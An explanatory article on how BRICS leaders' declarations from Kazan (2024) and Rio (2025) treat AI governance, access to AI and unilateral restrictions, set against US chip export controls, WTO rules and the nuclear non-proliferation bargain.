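# BRICS declarations on AI governance, access to AI and unilateral technology restrictions

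## What BRICS is and which technology restrictions are in dispute

BRICS is a forum of large emerging economies that takes its name from the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders have met every year since 2009 and adopt a joint declaration at each summit. Since 2024, those declarations have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) at some length. The leaders want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and fair access for developing countries to the technology and its components. They also object to restrictions that individual states impose unilaterally. The most relevant restrictions here are US licensing rules on the chips used to train and run advanced AI systems.

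### Members, partners and the Saudi question

Brazil, Russia, India and China started the group, and South Africa joined in 2011. In August 2023, the leaders met in Johannesburg and invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to join. Argentina declined. The expansion took effect on 1 January 2024, and Indonesia joined on 6 January 2025. At Kazan in October 2024, the leaders created a looser "partner country" status. Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda and Uzbekistan became partners in January 2025, and Vietnam followed in June.

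BRICS has eleven members if Saudi Arabia is one of them, which is unclear. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the Russian foreign ministry had to walk back a statement calling Saudi Arabia a member, and that the Saudi foreign minister offered only a stronger partnership at the Kazan summit. In 2025 two people with direct knowledge of Saudi policy told Reuters that the country had still not joined. It was negotiating with the United States at the time and did not want to risk American anger. Brazil, which chaired BRICS that year, still counted Saudi Arabia as a member. *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit* (D'Auria, 2025), an article for the chairship's website, refers to "11 full member states". *India's BRICS Chairship 2026* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues), a paper from the Indian think tank RIS, also treats Saudi Arabia as a full member.

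BRICS is often said to have ten members, which can mean two different things. BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS* refers to "ten countries" in its first line and then lists eleven. The "ten" is probably left over from 2024, when the count included Saudi Arabia and Indonesia had not yet joined. Writers who give ten members today usually mean the current list without Saudi Arabia.

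### How a declaration comes about

BRICS has no founding treaty, budget of its own or permanent secretariat, and BRICS Brasil states explicitly that the group is not an international organisation. The chair passes to another member each January. That member hosts the meetings and prepares the draft declaration, which the leaders' personal representatives, called "sherpas", then negotiate line by line. D'Auria counted more than 200 meetings before and around the 2025 summit.

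Every member has to agree to the final text of a declaration, or there is no joint text. Reuters reported that BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree on a communiqué in Rio de Janeiro in April 2025, and Brazil issued a statement in its own name as chair. Partner countries may endorse a declaration but do not have to. Of the ten partners in July 2025, D'Auria names three that did (Bolivia, Cuba and Malaysia).

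A declaration is a political commitment that no court or BRICS body can enforce, and a member that acts against one breaks no law. Other governments can still quote it back to that member. Later summits usually start from the agreed wording of earlier ones, so small changes are worth noticing. Saha and colleagues followed one phrase through five summits. In 2021 and 2022 the leaders supported a greater role for Brazil, India and South Africa on the UN Security Council, "backed by China and Russia". The phrase was missing in 2023 and 2024, and returned in 2025 without South Africa. Such changes are only clues. A phrase may be dropped because a member objected or because the new chair wanted a shorter text, and the drafts that would show the reason are private.

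Opposition to sanctions has been far steadier. Saha and colleagues found it in every declaration from 2021 to 2025. The usual term is "unilateral coercive measures", which means sanctions and similar pressure that a state applies without authority from the UN Security Council. Refraining from such sanctions is one of the criteria for admission to BRICS. The term less clearly covers export controls, which require a state's companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or know-how abroad. A government that withholds a licence is refusing to allow a sale, as governments have long done with weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

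### How the chip controls work

Training the most advanced AI models takes large clusters of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced type. American companies supply many of the other machines and much of the design software. A government with authority over one or two of these companies can therefore affect most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips.

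In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, holds that authority. Suppose a company in São Paulo wants to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that came to market in 2024. BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800, which is above the main control threshold of 4,800.

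An advanced chip made in Taiwan may never pass through the United States, but US export law still applies to it under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. Without it, US chip export controls would have little force, because so little of the manufacturing happens in the United States.

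Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the buyer. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, while D:1 covers national security concerns and D:4 covers missile technology. For some destinations an exporter needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse it unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. The location of the buyer's headquarters also matters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains May 2026 guidance that the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it operates. The São Paulo company's supplier has needed a licence since 19 November 2026.

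### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls of this kind on 7 October 2022, targeting China's access to advanced chips and the machines for making them. The controls did not cover chips with slow enough connections to other chips, and Nvidia soon sold versions for China that met this limit. The October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), revised the test for which chips were covered. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were under chip controls before their BRICS invitations took effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* also lists a new duty to notify BIS of certain exports just below the threshold.

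In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the "AI diffusion" rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination. It also placed the first controls on model weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training), covering the most advanced closed models. Exceptions to the licence requirement created what commentators called three tiers of countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 18 close allies had a broad exception, most other countries could receive limited amounts, and the new exceptions did not cover the arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

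For a country in the middle tier, the general ceiling was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200-class chips. Small orders did not count towards it. Companies could also apply for approval as trusted data-centre operators, but on unequal terms, according to a Hogan Lovells note on JD Supra. A firm from an allied country could seek a "universal" authorisation and build in most of the world, while a firm from India or Brazil could seek only a "national" one.

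Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and US partners and allies. The worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions, and for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau.

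In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. The conditions are heavy. For instance, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. In July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed the Emirati government and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence.

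The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the diffusion rule and closed a large gap in the controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could previously rent time on one legally in a foreign data centre, because BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, which is a small cluster by current standards. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

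BIS also added a licence requirement for five countries where it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. Brazil and Indonesia are BRICS members, Malaysia and Thailand are partner countries, and the fifth is Singapore. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Morrison Foerster points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

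The table shows each member's status under the diffusion rule and its position in December 2026. It draws on the rules above and on the country groups in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

| Member | Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Advanced chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Middle tier | Licence, except for US-owned buyers |
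| Russia | Shut out | Licence, presumption of denial |
| India | Middle tier | No licence for the country as such |
| China | Shut out | Licence; case-by-case review up to H200 class |
| South Africa | Middle tier | No licence for the country as such |
| Egypt | Middle tier | Licence |
| Ethiopia | Middle tier | No licence for the country as such |
| Iran | Shut out | Licence, presumption of denial |
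| UAE | Middle tier | Licence, except for the government and approved companies |
| Indonesia | Middle tier | Licence, except for US-owned buyers |
| Saudi Arabia (membership unclear) | Middle tier | Licence |

No BRICS member was in the top tier. Their access to chips otherwise differed widely, and it differs more now. India can import chips that Brazil needs permission to import, and the UAE has better terms than Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

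### The security case and the charge of discrimination

The United States argues that the same chips have both civilian and military uses. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help non-experts design chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and speed up military decisions. It added that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, so rules covering only China would not fully stop them.

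Critics respond that the controls sort buyers by nationality and closeness to the United States, regardless of what the buyers have done. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the November rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs and "never explains why". It suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, is to have a data centre. An American cloud company in São Paulo can still import the chips that its Brazilian competitor needs a licence for.

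Diversion through third countries is a problem for any control of this type and gives BIS a reason to look beyond China, but it does not show that Brazil is a riskier destination than India or South Africa. BIS's stated reasons for favouring the UAE also lend the critics some support. Officials cited the country's export-control system, which bears directly on diversion. But they also cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, which is also a BRICS member.

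### First BRICS steps on AI

In the Xiamen declaration of 2017, BRICS leaders listed AI among technologies for joint research, along with cloud computing and 5G. By the Beijing declaration of June 2022, they were also expressing concern about AI in relation to privacy, bias, manipulation, employment and a "singularity", and they encouraged members to work towards a common approach to governance.

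In August 2023, at the Johannesburg summit that enlarged BRICS, China's president, Xi Jinping, announced that the members had agreed to launch an AI study group, their first joint body on AI. It would be part of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, an existing network for telecommunications research. Xi wanted the study group to exchange information, guard against risks and work towards governance standards with broad support.

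## 2024: Brazil's G20 presidency and the Kazan declaration

Brazil held the G20 presidency in 2024, a year before it chaired BRICS. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, and as in BRICS, every member must agree to a joint declaration. Its members include the United States as well as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. A G20 text on AI is therefore a useful comparison for the Kazan declaration, which BRICS leaders negotiated without the United States in the same autumn.

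### Brazil's aims for AI

Brazil thought international debate on AI had neglected who owns the technology. The presidency complained on its website, in G20 Brasil's *Digital Economy*, that discussion had centred on generative models and ethical use. It wanted more attention to the concentration of "capacities, datasets, and infrastructure in a few actors".

Brazil's science ministry organised an event on the subject in Brasília in April 2024. According to the G20's summary, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, developed countries host 80% of the world's data centres, and the gap is even wider for high-performance computing. Participants worried that developing countries would export data to the Global North and depend on its technology companies. They discussed "digital sovereignty", a state's ability to govern AI and decide critical aspects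 of its own digital infrastructure. The summary recommends that developing countries train skilled people, set data policy, invest in computing and regulate platforms. The only way it suggests for them to get technology from abroad is voluntary transfer.

Brazil's president was blunter at the UN General Assembly that September, describing AI as "a true oligopoly of knowledge" and calling for intergovernmental governance "in which all States have a seat" (Lula da Silva, 2024, *Speech by President Lula*). He also condemned unilateral coercive measures against Cuba but did not mention export controls on chips. He objected to the oligopoly itself, which would exist even without such controls.

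### What the G20 could agree on

The digital ministers of the G20 (2024) adopted a declaration in Maceió, Brazil, on 13 September. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion* (2024) lists the United States, China, Russia and India among the governments behind it. The ministers acknowledged disparities between developed and developing countries and feared that AI could widen them. They wanted all countries to be able to develop expertise, use data and computing resources, and benefit from open-source technology. An annex based on the Brazilian presidency's contributions recommends helping countries "determine their own digital and AI future".

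The G20 ministers called for technology transfer to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", wording that richer countries have long preferred. A company can therefore refuse to share its technology, and a government can, without breaking this commitment, forbid the company to share it. The ministers also supported equitable access to the *benefits* of AI. A country can have those benefits, such as better diagnosis in its hospitals, while renting every model and chip from abroad.

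G20 leaders adopted the Rio declaration two months later. Its passage on AI is less substantial. The leaders promised to share AI's benefits equitably, build capacity in developing countries and include those countries' voices in governance discussions. They favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and recognised the role of the United Nations "alongside other existing fora". Those forums include the OECD and the G7, where the United States and its allies have far more influence than in the General Assembly.

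The leaders' AI passage omits the Maceió language on computing resources, open-source technology and technology transfer. It also omits Brazil's complaint about concentration, which the ministers had not adopted either. Neither AI text mentions restrictions on access to chips. The G20 leaders referred to semiconductors elsewhere, but only to support diversified supply chains for the energy transition.

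A likely reason for the silence on restrictions is that the United States could hardly have signed an objection to its own export controls, and that Japan, another G20 member, had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023. The presidency later described the outcome more generously in an undated G20 Brasil booklet, *A journey towards a just world and a sustainable planet for all*, writing that members had committed to enhancing the "strategic autonomy and digital sovereignty" of Global South economies. Neither phrase is in the AI passage that the leaders adopted or in the ministers' section on AI.

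### UN resolution 78/311

Both the G20 ministers and the BRICS leaders relied on the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as resolution 78/311. China introduced the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. According to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), it aims to narrow the AI divides between and within countries through knowledge sharing, funding and capacity-building assistance.

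The resolution is not binding, and the United States co-sponsored it, as Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reported. In March, the United States had sponsored its own resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China supported. So in mid-2024 both governments could endorse capacity building at the UN.

China and the United States disagreed about what the UN resolution implied. The text calls for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", a phrase that the state-owned China Daily quoted in the opening paragraph of *UNGA adopts proposal by China on AI* (Zhang, 2024). ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role, then strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI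 and chips. The United States evidently saw no contradiction between such restrictions and the resolution it had just co-sponsored.

### AI and data at Kazan

BRICS's *Kazan Declaration* (2024) has 134 paragraphs, and AI is the main subject of only one, paragraph 78, and part of another. In paragraph 77, the leaders encourage dialogue on AI aimed at an effective global governance framework "based on broad consensus". They want the framework to boost national economies and reduce the risks of malicious use, misinformation, privacy leaks and discrimination.

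In paragraph 78 of the Kazan declaration, the leaders support the UN in playing "an important role" in AI governance, which leaves room for other bodies without naming any. This is stronger support for the UN than the G20's wording, which names other forums alongside it. The leaders go further in paragraph 54, on the security of digital technology, where they underscore the UN's "leading role" and call one UN working group the "sole" global mechanism on the matter.

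The leaders then welcome resolution 78/311 but do not mention the American resolution from March, although the G20 ministers had cited both. The leaders also look forward to BRICS cooperation to help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity, but they name no sum, programme or date.

A month earlier, the communications ministers of BRICS (2024) had wanted the international community to respect and protect the right of all countries to develop and use AI "on an equal basis". This is the most direct claim to AI access in the BRICS texts of 2024, and the leaders did not repeat it. The ministers had also urged the BRICS study groups, including the one on AI that Xi announced in 2023, to start work "immediately". The leaders kept the request but dropped that word. More than a year after Xi's announcement, members were still discussing the draft terms of reference.

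The boldest demand that touches on AI is in paragraph 71, where the BRICS leaders call for a global data governance framework that would "distribute the monetary and non-monetary benefits of data with developing countries". The idea resembles the Convention on Biological Diversity's rules on genetic resources, under which a company that develops a drug from a country's plants may owe that country a share of the proceeds. If data worked the same way, a developer that trained a model on Brazilian or Nigerian data would owe something in return. The leaders do not explain who would pay, or how anyone would trace the value of one country's data inside a model trained on trillions of words. G20 leaders, by contrast, used their Rio declaration to endorse "data free flow with trust", a Japanese formula that prioritizes the movement of data.

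### Four kinds of restriction

The Kazan declaration does not contain the words "chip" or "semiconductor". The BRICS leaders dealt with restrictions in four ways, and it matters which one covers chip controls.

| Restriction | Paragraphs | The leaders' position | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | 9, 70 | Reject them and agree to "joint actions" against protectionist ones | Measure must be inconsistent with WTO rules |
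| Unilateral coercive measures | 10, 22 | Express deep concern and call for their elimination | "Unlawful", "contrary to international law" |
| Unilateral actions affecting digital supply chains | 54 | Oppose them | None in law; it is enough that the action "could undermine" cooperation |
| Export controls | 46 | Recall their own obligations and seek a balance with peaceful use | Exchange must be for peaceful purposes |

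The condition on "unlawful unilateral coercive measures" is ambiguous. It can refer only to those unilateral coercive measures that are unlawful, or it can imply that all of them are. Russia and Iran, both under heavy Western sanctions, have good reason to prefer the second reading, while a government that wants to keep some freedom to impose sanctions can accept the declaration under the first.

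Paragraph 54 is the easiest to apply to chip controls, because a complaining state would not have to prove that the United States had broken any rule. But it covers the security of digital products and networks, and would apply at least as well to a ban on Chinese telecoms equipment. In paragraph 83 the leaders also oppose protectionist measures that "deliberately disrupt" global supply chains, whether or not those measures break any rule. The rest of that paragraph concerns carbon border taxes and other environmental trade measures.

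The leaders refer to export controls by name only in paragraph 46, and they do not condemn them. They begin by recalling their states' obligations under "relevant internationally recognised legal instruments". One of these is Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to control exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In paragraph 44, the leaders call for the resolution's full implementation. BRICS governments therefore accept export controls in principle but object to some uses of them, and paragraph 46 contains the basis for such objections.

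### The nuclear bargain

That principle is a right of states to what the leaders call "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials, and scientific and technical knowledge for peaceful purposes. The wording closely follows Article IV of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gives its parties a right to the same exchange for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The BRICS leaders changed the order of the list and left out the word "nuclear". China had already pressed for a general version of this right at the UN. In December 2021, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, despite American opposition.

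In the NPT, the right of access is part of a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II never to acquire them. Under Article III, they accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Article III also forbids any party to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, unless inspections cover the material. In return, these states get access to civilian technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament.

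AI has no such bargain. No state has renounced military AI, and no inspectorate can enter a data centre in Shenzhen or São Paulo to check how its chips are being used. Verification would also be harder than it is for uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, knowing roughly how much a bomb needs. They could count chips too, but the same cluster might run a hospital's diagnostic model one week and help to design a weapon the next, on identical hardware. A supplier that exports chips "for peaceful purposes" has little more than the buyer's word that they will be used that way. On this view, paragraph 46 includes the benefit of the nuclear bargain but not the obligations that states accepted in return.

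The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent for access without verification. Its Article X promises the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes, in nearly the same words as the paragraph, and the convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The better reply is that Brazil consented to the NPT but not to the chip controls. It joined the treaty in 1998 knowing what it was accepting and what it would receive. BIS, the American licensing agency, decides alone which buyers need a licence for chips, and it can reverse its decisions, as it did for Brazil in November 2026. BIS also set the terms on which it would trust a foreign data-centre operator, and it could change them without giving the operator's government a say. On this argument, if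 the United States wants assurances from other states, it should offer them a treaty that grants a secure right of access in exchange.

The nuclear case supports this complaint only in part, because nuclear suppliers also acted outside the treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a small group of exporting countries, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began to agree restrictions among themselves, and developing countries have protested about them ever since. India never joined the NPT, which it regards as discriminatory, so it has no claim under Article IV. This may be why the Kazan text refers to members' "respective" obligations.

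The lack of consent is a good reason to negotiate a regime, but it does not give buyers a right to advanced chips before one exists. The leaders at Kazan asked for "dialogue and cooperation" on export controls but did not offer inspections of their own data centres, which China and Russia would have had to be among the first to accept.

### Would a chip control break WTO rules?

A state that has made no treaty commitment to trade is generally free to stop trading. The International Court of Justice held this in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, although it also found that the American embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries. For chips, the most relevant commitments are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. These commitments matter because, in paragraphs 9 and 70 of the Kazan declaration, the BRICS leaders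 object only to measures inconsistent with WTO rules.

Suppliers need a US licence to sell advanced chips to a Brazilian company. GATT Article XI prohibits export restrictions other than duties and similar charges, and expressly covers those imposed through export licences. A licence that officials may refuse is such a restriction. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to trade with one country must give it to all WTO members, so Brazil has a second complaint if its buyers need a licence and India's do not. For chips shipped from Taiwan, the United States would be restricting another economy's exports, and Brazil would have to persuade a panel that Article XI covers this. Apart from that question, the licence requirement looks like a breach unless an exception applies.

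The exception is Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms or to other goods traded "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment, or be taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that the words "which it considers" leave the decision entirely to the member that invokes the article, so a panel can only note the invocation.

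The first panel to rule on this, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), disagreed. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued, as did the United States, that the panel could not review its decision. The panel held that a member may judge for itself what is necessary, but that a panel must decide objectively whether there is a war or an emergency. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, which excludes ordinary political or economic disputes. The member must also state its security interest in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect it. Russia passed these tests and won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly counted as an emergency.

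The same tests give different results for different buyers of chips. The United States could very probably justify restrictions on Russia by pointing to the war in Ukraine. To justify restrictions on China, it would have to show that the rivalry between the two countries amounts to an emergency, or that the chips would supply the Chinese military, at least indirectly. The military supply argument looks stronger for blocking a sale to a company with military contracts than for a blanket control on a whole country. A panel considered the emergency argument in December 2022, in a case about American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, and accepted that relations were tense but did not find them bad enough to be an emergency.

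Brazil's case depends on China's. The United States has no emergency in its relations with Brazil, but it could argue that the licence requirement for Brazil stops chips from reaching China. If a panel accepted that there was an emergency with China, it would then ask only whether the requirement for Brazil was a plausible response. BIS's more lenient treatment of India would weaken the American argument but might not defeat it, because plausibility is an easy standard to meet.

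China brought its own complaint, DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip controls. The United States agreed to consultations but maintained that national security questions should not be settled at the WTO. When the leaders met at Kazan almost two years later, the case was still in consultations and China had not asked for a panel. A ruling for China would have had little legal effect. The Appellate Body, which hears WTO appeals, had been unable to function since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government could therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did after the Hong Kong decision. Iran could not have brought a case because it was not a WTO member.

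In October 2024 there was no ruling that chip controls were inconsistent with WTO rules, and no court could give a final one. Each BRICS government could sign paragraphs 9 and 70 while holding its own opinion on whether they covered American chips. The BRICS leaders called for new Appellate Body members "without further delay" and for a binding system with two levels of judgment. In Rio a month later, with the United States taking part, the G20 leaders committed to "conducting discussions" on a working dispute system and did not mention the Appellate Body in that passage.

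## 2025: the Rio statement on the global governance of AI

Brazil took over the BRICS chair from Russia in January 2025 and proposed that the leaders adopt a separate text on AI. At the Kazan summit the previous October, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had told the other leaders that they could not accept "apartheid" in access to vaccines, as had happened in the pandemic, or in the development of AI, according to Brasil de Fato's *In speech at BRICS summit, Lula defends taxation of the super-rich* (2024). In 2021, rich countries had bought most of the early vaccine doses, and some producing countries, including India, had held back exports.

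### Why a separate text

On 26 February 2025, Lula argued to the sherpas, the leaders' negotiators, that AI must not become the monopoly of "a few countries and a few companies" (*Speech by President Lula at the opening of the First Meeting*). He wanted BRICS to put the state back at the centre of the debate on AI, under UN auspices, and said that public interest and digital sovereignty "must prevail over corporate greed".

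The separate statement covered AI at greater length than the paragraph and a half it received at Kazan. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, reported that the guidelines would shape the group's common stance in negotiations, especially with the rich countries that lead AI development.

AI governance caused little open disagreement. Mustafa reports in *Brasil leads first BRICS Sherpa meeting with unanimous support for its priorities* that the sherpas backed all six of Brazil's priorities in February, including AI governance. BRICS Brasil's *BRICS negotiators advance declarations on health, climate change, and artificial intelligence* reports that they finished their preparations at a five-day meeting that ended on 4 July. The leaders adopted the Rio AI statement two days later, and D'Auria notes that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia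 and Cuba, also endorsed it.

Lula told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of billionaires", as Africanews' *BRICS call for IMF reform, fairer AI governance* (2025) reported. The adopted text is milder. The leaders affirm the "leading role of governments" but do not criticise large technology companies. Their only warning about AI in the hands of a few appears in a paragraph on future systems.

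### What the leaders agreed

The Rio AI statement by BRICS leaders has 21 short paragraphs in five parts, and all of its guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". The leaders therefore accepted no limits on their own armed forces. They also did not answer the American case for chip controls, because that case rests largely on military use. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately in Geneva since 2014, which is a fair reason to keep weapons out of a text about development but a weaker reason to ignore dual-use chips.

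At Kazan in 2024, BRICS leaders supported "an important role" for the UN in AI governance. In Rio they wanted the UN "at its core" and wrote that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". They still recognised "complementary" regional and multi-stakeholder bodies, which describes the African Union better than the G7. They also promised to help start the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, two UN bodies that governments had agreed to create in September 2024.

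The leaders then declare digital sovereignty and the right to development "central" to AI governance. They say each country may write its own AI rules, build research capacity and pursue "technological autonomy". The United States, the largest designer of AI chips, cast the only vote against the right to development when the UN General Assembly proclaimed it in 1986.

The leaders want fair competition and no "regulatory fragmentation", but they also affirm every country's right to set its own rules. A company selling a diagnostic model across the group could therefore face eleven sets of requirements. The leaders propose interoperable standards, which would let different national rules work together.

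The leaders want developing countries to have "equitable, agreed upon, safe, and secure access" to data, subject to privacy, intellectual property and national security. The AI statement omits Kazan's bolder idea of sharing the proceeds from data, but paragraph 66 of the general declaration, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), includes it and adds citizens to the beneficiaries.

The paragraph on intellectual property favours copyright holders. It supports payment for their work, protection against unauthorised use by AI developers, and transparency about a model's inputs and outputs. Payment would help a newspaper in Lagos or a musician in Salvador but raise costs for a local company training its first model. The leaders also want to safeguard international technology transfer, and they omit the G20 ministers' condition that it be "voluntary".

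The leaders encourage open-source development and "resource-efficient, specialized, and open" models, in line with national policies. Anyone can download an open model and adapt it to a local language without asking its developer. Running it for millions of users still takes chips, so open source reduces dependence on model owners more than on hardware makers. Smaller, specialised models would reduce both.

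Several paragraphs deal with AI's effects within countries. The leaders want to protect workers from displacement and more intense work, limit AI's use of energy and water, and teach students to question what a model produces. They call for independent audits to find discriminatory bias and for humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight". They also want development banks to help pay for infrastructure, but name no amount.

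The statement's safety paragraph covers "both immediate and long-term risks". In it, the leaders call for systems designed to detect and prevent misuse, such as fraud and computer attacks. They also want a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They do not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They want AGI research to help economic growth, especially in emerging markets and developing countries, and fear that control by a few actors would worsen inequality and create new forms of dependence.

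### What the wording would ask of a chip exporter

The Rio AI statement begins its paragraph on access with the general principle that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". BRICS communications ministers had made nearly the same claim in September 2024, but the leaders left it out at Kazan. The Rio version omits the ministers' phrase "on an equal basis". The statement does not contain the words "export controls", "chip" or "semiconductor".

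The statement says the right holds for countries "irrespective of their stage of economic development". This wording is poorly suited to a complaint about American export controls, which are not based on a country's wealth. In July 2025 the United States was restricting chip sales to China, the world's second-largest economy, but not to Ethiopia. An American official could accept that poor countries have the same right to AI as rich ones and still refuse a licence on security grounds.

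The leaders then "underline international cooperation to facilitate access to AI technology and critical components". At a minimum, this would mean that a chip-exporting state helps buyers with finance or technical advice. On a stronger reading, its officials would approve export licences unless they had a specific reason to refuse. The leaders do not say which they mean. Nor do they define "critical components", which could cover only finished chips, or also the memory attached to them and the lithography machines used to make them. The machines may matter more to China than finished chips, because it wants to make its own.

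In the same sentence, the leaders want to "remove barriers" to "financial resources required for AI research and innovation". They are asking for money rather than objecting to export licences.

The leaders come closest to such an objection in the paragraph on open source, where they want to "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains". A licence requirement is a barrier in the ordinary sense. The leaders also attach no legal test, whereas at Kazan they rejected only trade restrictions inconsistent with WTO rules. A government could therefore use the phrase against a lawful control. But they propose to avoid barriers through "meaningful participation" and "inclusive collaborative approaches", so an exporting state could reply that it had consulted buyers before it tightened its rules. The call to avoid barriers would also apply to China, which in April 2025 began to require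 licences for exports of several rare earths, some of which are used in chipmaking equipment.

In the last relevant passage, the leaders say that technical standards must not become "barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies". An exporting state would have to let developing countries help write the standards, and could not design them around its own companies' products. The leaders do not explain how to tell a barrier from a legitimate safety requirement, although any demanding security test costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. It is also unclear whether the passage covers conditions that a government attaches to a licence, such as the security requirements for trusted data-centre operators in the American diffusion rule, because a licensing agency is not a standards body.

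### Changes since Kazan

BRICS leaders adopted the general Rio declaration on the same day. Paragraph 16 summarises the AI statement, and other paragraphs cover sanctions, trade and digital security. The table compares these paragraphs with the corresponding ones in the Kazan declaration.

| Subject | Kazan, October 2024 | Rio, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UN role in AI governance | "An important role" (78) | "At its core" (16) |
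| Export controls | Balance between non-proliferation and peaceful use (46) | No counterpart |
| Unilateral actions in the digital field | Opposed if they could undermine cooperation or supply chains (54) | Clause missing from the corresponding paragraph (40) |
| Unilateral coercive measures | Deep concern and a call for their elimination (10, 22) | Condemnation and a call for their elimination; they deepen the digital divide (14) |
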